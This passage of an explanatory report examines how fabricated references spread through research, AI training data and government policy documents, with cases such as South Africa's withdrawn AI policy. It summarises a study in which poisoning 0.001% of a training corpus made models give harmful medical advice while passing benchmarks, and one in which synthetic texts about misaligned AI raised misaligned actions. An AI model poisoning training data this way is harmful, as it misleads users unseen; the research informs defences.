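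Live search is a more likely explanation than training data for at least the early answers, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a demonstration of how training data shape a model's answers. Collecting training text, training a model on it and testing it before release usually takes longer than the few months between the first posts and April, while a search tool can find a new page within days. Asking the same models with search switched off would have shown which explanation was right.

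Answers to direct questions about "bixonimania" are weaker evidence, because a chatbot might treat any medical-sounding word as a real condition. The test therefore needed a comparison with an invented name that nobody had posted online. Answers to questions about symptoms are much more convincing, because the user hadn't supplied the name. In Osmanovic Thunström's conversations, the chatbot suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

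A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this paper made the models more confident, but the interview includes no measurements from before and after its publication.

The experiment is about false claims more than fabricated references. The preprints were real documents with invented contents, so a reference to one would have passed a check for existence. The server has since taken them down, and a reader who follows such a reference now may wrongly conclude that the preprint never existed.

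### A nonsense phrase that models learned

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has no scientific meaning, is better evidence that training can preserve an error. According to Gizmodo, it came from the digitisation of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in columns. The software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

The phrase resurfaced in papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error. ZME Science explains that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. The phrase has appeared in at least 22 papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that most of those found by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, had authors from Iran. This fits a translation error, but Magazinov suspected that an AI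 model had picked up the phrase and that others had plagiarised its output.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. This is a more direct test than the bixonimania experiment, because GPT-3 had no search tool and must have learned the phrase in training.

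Phantom references may not behave the same way. The snippets led the model almost to the phrase, and few other words could plausibly follow. A whole reference can vary in many more ways, and the models that Topaz and colleagues tested almost never reproduced a published fabrication.

Tay proposes a better test, which is whether known old phantoms turn up in models' answers more often than expected by chance. Williamson's phantom would be a good candidate because it has so many citations. The tester would need to switch off search and compare the phantom with equally plausible titles that have never appeared in print. Otherwise, the tester couldn't tell whether a model had memorized the title or generated it afresh.

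### Reviews that inherit reference lists

A language model can also repeat a fabricated reference when someone gives it earlier papers and asks for a literature review, because it may copy the reference from a paper's list without opening the cited work. Human authors have long copied references this way too, but a person using a model can produce many more reviews.

The evidence for this route is mostly circumstantial. Williamson suspects, based on style, that AI models wrote most of the papers citing the phantom, but style doesn't show where a paper's references came from. A model could have found the phantom by searching, or invented it again. Most fabricated references in preprints remain in the published journal versions, so they are available to be copied into later reviews.

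DeLuca gave a chatbot a list of real references and asked it only to format them, but it added false details. An author could therefore start with real sources and end up with chimeric references without asking the chatbot to recommend any. Reference managers avoid this risk because they format lists with ordinary software.

### Whether rates below 1% harm a model

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* warns of a feedback loop in which future models learn the fabricated references that today's models produce. For support it cites Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. That study trained each successive generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits in various colours. The damage was much milder when a tenth of the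 original human text stayed in the training set.

A later study, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data but not when it was added to them, which is closer to how the web grows. In response, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. All three studies concern whole bodies of machine-written text, so none tests the effect of a few false entries in human-written bibliographies.

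A simple comparison suggests that fabricated references in training data have little direct effect on how often models fabricate references. The excess rate of unmatched references on arXiv was 0.39% in August 2025. If a model imitated those reference lists perfectly, about 0.4% of its references would be fabricated as a result. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, models released in 2026 fabricated 35% of the references they were asked to recall. Nearly all of those must come from the models' own guessing, so removing every fabricated reference from the training data would barely change the rate.

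But the small share isn't reassuring in itself. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than clean models to make harmful medical statements, yet did as well on standard benchmarks.

Fabricated references could easily make up a similar share of a corpus. Suppose papers supply 2% of the corpus's tokens, and reference lists take up a fifth of each paper (2,000 of 10,000 tokens). If 0.39% of the references are fabricated, the fabricated ones account for about 0.0016% of all tokens (0.02 × 0.2 × 0.0039).

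The planted medical articles repeatedly pushed the model towards the same false claims, whereas most phantom references have little in common with one another. A false title about cancer screening doesn't reinforce one about computer vision. The exceptions are phantom references that many papers repeat, especially when each paper also repeats a finding attributed to the nonexistent work. A model may then learn the false finding even if it never reproduces the reference.

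A direct experiment would be to train two models on the same corpus, replacing the fabricated references with real ones for one of them, and compare the fabricated references and the claims in their outputs. The difference in fabricated references would probably be too small to detect without a very large sample.

### Training on writing about AI

Developers train models on a lot of writing about AI, including predictions that AI systems will deceive or disobey people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora containing different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%.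 Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

This is good evidence that descriptions of AI in a corpus can change a model's behavior, at least at that size and when researchers deliberately add many such documents. It has little to do with references, because the experiment changed what the documents claimed about AI systems, not whether the works they cited existed.

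The experiment has one indirect connection to fabricated references. The added documents were synthetic, so a text doesn't have to be true to affect a model. If many papers described an invented study in which AI systems resisted shutdown, the description might affect a model trained on them, but an accurate discussion of the same behaviour with correct references might affect it just as much. Checking references would therefore do almost nothing to control this effect, and the experiment gives no reason to treat false references in writing on AI risk as especially dangerous to models.

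### Marking and removing records

The least disruptive remedy is for Google Scholar to mark citation-only records more clearly. Tay suggests adding warnings, showing where a record came from, or requiring extra steps before someone can use it. A label such as "known only from other papers' reference lists" would be much more informative than "CITATION". The warning also has to stay attached when a library system or reference manager imports the record.

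Marking fabricated references is worthwhile even if it prevents only some of the copying. Suppose each paper that cites a fabricated reference leads an average of *r* other papers to cite it too. If *r* is below 1, a fabricated reference that starts in one paper will eventually appear in an average of 1/(1 − *r*) papers. That is ten papers if *r* is 0.9, but fewer than two if marking halves *r* to 0.45. These values are made up, but they show why halving the rate of copying can reduce the total by much more than half.

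Removing all citation-only records would go further, but readers would also lose the records of real books, reports and blog posts, which are especially important in writing on AI consciousness and AI risk. Scopus and Web of Science offer a compromise by keeping unmatched references in separate search features. Google Scholar could do the same, and delete a record only when someone has confirmed that the work doesn't exist. Williamson could settle one such case with a short message if Google gave named authors an easy way to send one.

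Google Scholar has acted against false records before. RNZ's *Fake citations causing real-world damage* (2025) describes Larry Richardson, a cat whose 12 fake papers received nearly 150 citations within hours. Google Scholar recognised the fraud after a week. A cat's profile full of fakes is much easier to judge than a single plausible title credited to a real professor, so the case shows that removal is possible, but not that it would be quick or reliable for ordinary fabricated references.

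Deleting a record also leaves the citing papers on the web, where search tools can still find them. Journals would have to correct at least 77 papers to remove all the false evidence for Williamson's phantom reference.

### Passing on retractions

Publishers can't retract a work that never existed, but they can correct or retract the papers that cite it. Those notices help only if indexes record them and authors read them. Massive Science describes a study of citations to a fraudulent paper on omega-3 supplements for lung disease. Eleven years after the paper's retraction, 96% of the papers citing it didn't mention the retraction, and 41% described the fraudulent study in detail without mentioning it.

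Indexes should show a retraction wherever the paper appears, including in search results and exported references. They could also stop counting citations from retracted papers, so that a fabricated reference cited mainly by bad papers would look less credible as publishers retracted them. This would work slowly, since publishers had issued notices of any kind for few of the papers in the *Lancet* audit.

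Preprint servers need to replace anything they take down with a notice. If a page for the bixonimania preprints stated that they were a hoax, people and search tools could find the reason for their removal. An empty page contains nothing to counter the papers that still cite the disease.

### Filtering training corpora

Developers could try to delete false references before training, but it is hard to remove errors without also removing legitimate text. Information for Practice's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* reproduces a warning from Snoswell and colleagues that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete articles explaining the mistake. Outsiders can't easily check what developers have filtered, because OpenAI and many others don't publish precise details of their training data.

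Using a reference checker to clean training data would delete many more real references than fabricated ones. Suppose 0.4% of references are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. It would delete about 13 real references for every fabricated one. Many of the real ones would be books, reports and little-known papers, so the famous works that the model already favours would make up an even larger share of the references that remain.

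Developers can avoid judging each reference by leaving reference lists out of training data altogether. Meta did this with the arXiv papers it used to train its first LLaMA model, released in 2023. However, the model also loses millions of correct references and may be worse at recalling real works. This tradeoff is reasonable for a model that will always look references up, but poor for one that people will use without search.

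A better use of filtering is to remove whole documents that are mostly false, such as hoax papers and articles whose references are largely invented. These documents are rarer than sound papers with an isolated bad reference, people can check them by hand, and their false claims are more likely to do harm.

### Checking identifiers at retrieval

Checking each reference when a system retrieves it is the remedy most likely to help users soon, because it works even if the web and the training corpus remain contaminated. Academic tools can insert references directly from their databases, as in the design Tay describes. A general search tool has no closed collection to draw on, so it should look for the work's own page or its record in a registry such as Crossref, and not count a mention in someone else's bibliography as evidence that the work exists.

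If the reference has an identifier, the tool should compare its title and full author list with the registered record. That comparison would have exposed the reference DeLuca assembled from two real ones, because no single record would have matched all its fields.

If a reference has no identifier, the tool should report that it couldn't confirm the work and list where it searched. Treating every such work as false would penalise books and institutional reports, but treating a citation-only record as confirmation would mean accepting Williamson's phantom reference.

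The tool should also check whether a publisher has retracted or withdrawn the work since it was indexed. None of these checks would have stopped the bixonimania preprints while they were online, because they were real documents whose authors and titles matched their records. The tool would have had to read as far as the methods section to catch them.

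## Using the research literature in policy

Fabricated references can undermine a policy document in two ways. Its drafters may insert one themselves, usually by taking it from a chatbot without looking it up. They may also cite a real paper without knowing that its claim depends on a source that doesn't exist. News reports often fail to distinguish the two. A drafter can prevent the first error in a few minutes by looking up the reference, but no check of the document's own reference list will reveal the second.

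A reader can tell whether a policy's drafters inserted a fabricated reference or inherited the error from a source by first looking up each entry in the policy's reference list. If a listed work doesn't exist, the drafters inserted it, wherever they found it, since they can't have read it. If every listed work exists, the reader can check what those works cite for the claims that the policy borrows. If one of these cited works doesn't exist, the drafters inherited the error.

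In all the well-documented government cases, officials or consultants introduced the fabricated references while preparing the documents. There seems to be no confirmed case of a policy that inherited an error from the research literature, although nobody appears to have searched for one systematically. The scandals are therefore good evidence that officials and consultants don't check their references, but almost no evidence that bad research has misled governments.

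### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. TechCentral adds that the draft credited several people with foundational research on topics they had never written about. The day before News24's story, the organisation Article One had written to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. In *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, he says the "most plausible explanation" is that drafters included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

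ITWeb later wrote "as many as six", which turns News24's minimum into a maximum. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gave the share as "at least 10%" of the references to academic sources. Six out of 67 is 9%, so both figures can be right if no more than 60 of the entries were academic.

The draft had gone through internal review and the cabinet before publication. Malatsi told parliament in May that the department had noticed nothing wrong until the press did (TechCabal, *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink*, 2026). By September the minister had conceded that the department hadn't interrogated the bibliography (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). *New sources of inaccuracy?* compares the stages at which an AI error can be missed to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes sometimes line up. If three reviewers each have an even chance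 of catching a false reference, and work independently, one in eight gets past them all. But if each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked the bibliography, every false reference gets through.

Two officials, whom the department suspended as a precaution, acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave parliament a different explanation for the references, saying that officials had translated a Chilean document from Spanish and used it as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

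If that account is right, the false references came from outside the department, but this would still be an insertion. Drafters who relied on the Chilean document in good faith would have cited it, not listed works they can't have opened. Translating a real article's title can make the article hard to find, but it doesn't explain why researchers were credited with subjects they never wrote about. Anyone who has the Chilean document could largely settle the question by checking whether it contains the six entries.

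Redrafting the policy has been slow. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft. The department first planned to publish a new version for comment in January 2027. By late October, it aimed only to get the draft to the cabinet by March 2027 and seek public comment after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026).

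At three minutes per reference, one official could have looked up all 67 in under three and a half hours. A spot check of eight random entries would have missed all six fictitious ones about 45% of the time.

### KPMG's report and the Minnesota declaration

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on businesses' use of AI agents, with 45 citations. GPTZero analysed the citations and found that some were fabricated or garbled. KPMG then took the report down (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*; Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*). GPTZero's software also flags real works, but a false alarm is unlikely here because KPMG withdrew the report.

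The report was public for about eight months, during which officials could have relied on its unsupported claims. Nobody seems to have looked for policy documents that cite it, though this would be a fairly easy way to search for a confirmed case.

The Minnesota case involves a state law against election deepfakes. To defend the law in court, the state's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher who studies technology and deception. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting it. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration from evidence.

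Hancock inserted the references, but the state's lawyers said they hadn't known about them. Their reliance on his declaration is the closest documented case to an inherited error, though it happened in a lawsuit and involved a statement they had commissioned rather than published research. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

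### Health, welfare and teenage pregnancy

The best-known American case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which the White House released in May 2025. NOTUS's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) found that seven of its more than 500 sources didn't appear to exist. One was a study of adolescent anxiety credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told the reporters that the citation was wrong. The legal news service Law360 reported that some entries also contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version.

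HealthDay (2026) cites a different count, by *The Washington Post*, which found at least 21 dead links among 522 footnotes, though a dead link doesn't by itself show that a reference was fabricated.

Two cases in 2025 involved Deloitte, another consulting firm. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney found references to nonexistent works in its report for the Australian government on a system for penalising welfare recipients. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. In November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the firm's plan to address a shortage of nurses and doctors in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited several nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. Deloitte inserted these references, but any decision that either government based on one would rest on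 false evidence. Nobody has identified such a decision.

The most recent case affected policy more directly. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services told applicants for teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its grant notices cited seven articles in support. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), two of them don't exist, and three were never published in the journals named. The researchers listed for those three had published similarly titled articles elsewhere, but those articles didn't support the department's claims. One, which the notice cited on adolescents' decisions, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners.

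Crosscheck concludes that five of the seven were "not real". That fits a broad definition of fabrication, but an auditor who counted only invented works would find two. In Cooper (2026), *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a federal judge barred the department from implementing the new policy until the court makes a final ruling. The accompanying opinion says only that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims.

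The references were only one reason for the order. The judge also found, more broadly, that the department had imposed "unexplained criteria", according to Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs. HealthDay reported that the ruling might block funding cuts for now, but *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) explains that the judge declined to reinstate the grants that the department had cancelled in June.

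| Document | Faults became public | False or misattributed references | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert declaration, Minnesota | November 2024 | 3 | Judge excluded it |
| US children's health report | May 2025 | At least 7 of more than 500 | Corrected version |
| Deloitte, Australia | August 2025 | Several | Corrected version and partial refund |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | November 2025 | Several | Deloitte promised corrections |
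| South Africa's draft AI policy | April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 | Withdrawal |
| KPMG, *Total Experience* | June 2026 | Some of 45 | Withdrawal |
| US teen pregnancy grants | August 2026 | 5 of 7 | Judge blocked the policy for now |

The number of false references is a poor guide to the harm they do. The teen pregnancy notices had only five, but by law three-quarters of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The department conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, so the seven articles were most of the evidence it offered for a requirement that needed evidence. In South Africa, by contrast, Malatsi told parliament that much of the draft's content had not faced significant challenge, Dludla of Reuters reports.

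### How an error could reach an official assessment

Suppose a paper on AI in hospitals credits an invented study with the finding that a diagnostic tool halves missed cancers. The finding could then travel like this:

1. A review article repeats the finding and cites the paper.
2. A guideline or an official assessment cites the review.
3. A health ministry cites the assessment when it decides to buy the tool.

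The ministry's reference list now includes a real assessment that makes the claim. The invented study is three documents away, and each retelling has probably left out some detail that might have made a reader suspicious.

Only parts of this route have been observed. Published biomedical reviews contain fabricated references, authors copy phantom references from one another, and a peer-reviewed paper described the invented disease bixonimania as an emerging condition. Nobody seems to have shown that the advice in a guideline or official assessment changed because of an invented study. The possibility is inferred from how committees use reviews.

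A systematic review that pools results has some protection against fabricated references. The reviewers have to open each study to get its sample size and outcomes, and they can't open one that doesn't exist. An invented study's supposed finding could still enter through the introduction or discussion, where authors often cite works without taking data from them. A guideline committee can therefore rely more on a review's data tables than on its background section. Writing on AI risk rarely pools results in this way, so policy staff who use it usually have to trace the citations themselves.

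Checking for fabricated references is most efficient when the review is being written, because one author who looks for the original study protects every later document that relies on the review. The ministry has the last chance to catch the error, by tracing the claim from the assessment back to the review and then to the study.

Suppose a policy's argument depends on eight sources, and the key claim in each comes from one reference it cites. If a share *p* of such references is faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight claims is affected is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

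| Fault | Assumed rate | Chance that it affects at least one of eight claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference, at PubMed Central's rate | 0.27% | 2% |
| Fabricated reference, at SSRN's rate | 1.91% | 14% |
| Major misreporting of a real source, at the rate in medical papers | 8.0% | 49% |

The rates come from other kinds of writing and may not carry over to policy sources, but they differ enough to matter for how staff spend their time. Someone who traces a claim to its origin is much more likely to find a real study that doesn't support it than to find no study at all.

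### Checking a report with 60 references

In an invented example, a short report with 60 references recommends that a ministry require independent tests of AI systems before agencies use them to decide benefit claims. Staff have a day to check the report.

1. They write the recommendation in one sentence and list the claims it needs. For each reference, they ask whether the recommendation, a figure in it or its legal basis would change if the source disappeared. For eight references the answer is yes. The other 52 supply background, definitions or credit.
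2. They confirm that the eight works exist, using the manual checks described earlier, and save a copy of each.
3. They read the passage behind each claim, with enough of the surrounding text to see what conditions apply.
4. Where a source is only repeating someone else's finding, they find the original study and read that too.
5. They look up the other 52 references.
6. They decide whether the recommendation still stands before they replace any source.

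The results for the eight might look like this:

| Claim | Source | What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies already use such systems | Government survey | Supports the claim | Keep it |
| One system wrongly refused many people | Auditor's report | Supports the claim | Keep it |
| Wrong refusals cause lasting hardship | Journal article | Real, but studied loan applicants | Narrow the claim |
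| Tests find such errors in advance | Review article | Real, but the study it relies on doesn't exist | Look for other evidence |
| A test costs little | Consultancy report | No trace of the report | Delete the figure and ask testing firms for prices |
| The ministry has the power to require tests | Statute | Supports the claim | Keep it |
| A similar rule works abroad | Foreign government's evaluation, via a news story | The evaluation supports the claim | Cite the evaluation itself |
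| Officials seldom overrule the software | Experiment | Supports the claim | Keep it |

The drafters introduced the reference to the missing consultancy report themselves, and staff can catch it with a simple search. They copied the other error from the review article, and staff find it only by checking the study the article cites. The second error matters more because there is little reason to require tests if nobody knows whether they find the errors they are meant to catch. If staff can't find other evidence, they could recommend a trial in one agency instead of a rule for all agencies.

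Checking a policy document's 60 references takes about eight hours. Looking them all up takes three hours at three minutes each, reading eight sources takes four hours at half an hour each, and tracing two claims to their original sources takes another hour. Staff with only half a day should read the eight sources first. They should still do the rest later, because critics will judge a public document by the worst entries in its reference list.

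### What to require of contractors

A government that commissions a report can make the contractor do most of this work. The contract should require, along with the report:

- a list of the references that carry each conclusion, with a copy of each source and the relevant page number
- the name of the person who read each of those sources
- a statement of where the contractor and any subcontractors used AI, including for editing and translation
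- free correction of any false reference, with part of the fee held back until the ministry's staff have finished checking

Requiring copies of the cited studies matters more than requiring a statement about AI use. In South Africa the drafters didn't disclose that they had used ChatGPT, and a contractor may not know whether a subcontractor used AI. Malatsi argued, according to Moonstone, that institutions need systems that can check what people submit, instead of relying on them to disclose AI use. Nobody can supply a copy of a nonexistent study without forging it, and someone who tries to find the copy will discover the problem before the ministry does. Staff still have to read the copies. The same requirements would suit a ministry's own drafters.

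### Correcting a published document

For each false reference, a correction notice should identify the sentence that relied on it and state what supports the sentence now. If nothing does, the drafters should remove the sentence and any recommendation that depends on it. Drafters who only replace the reference may be tempted to search for a source that fits a conclusion they have already published. Rudge raised this objection to Deloitte's corrected Australian report, which sometimes replaced one invented reference with several new ones. Rudge thought this suggested that the original claims weren't based on any particular evidence.

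Deloitte said that its corrections didn't affect the findings of either report. That can be true if the false references were only background. To show this, a contractor needs to identify the sources that the findings depend on, which is another reason to ask for a list of those sources at the start.

When a document with fabricated references is corrected, someone other than the original drafter should check the new version from scratch. Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, describes a court case from June 2026 in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited nonexistent cases, then cited more in their corrected brief.

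Whether to correct a document or withdraw it depends on which references are false. If the eight references in the example are sound and only a background reference is false, the ministry can publish a dated correction and leave the consultation open. If the evidence that the tests work doesn't exist, people have been commenting on a proposal that lacks its main support, and the ministry should withdraw it and consult again. According to The Citizen, South Africa's review panel will authenticate every reference and can recommend removing material as well as replacing citations. The department could make the panel's work more useful by listing the proposals in the draft that relied on the six fictitious works.

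The ministry should also notify every agency that has used the document, and keep the old version online with a clear notice at the top. Other reports may already cite it, and their readers will need to see what changed.
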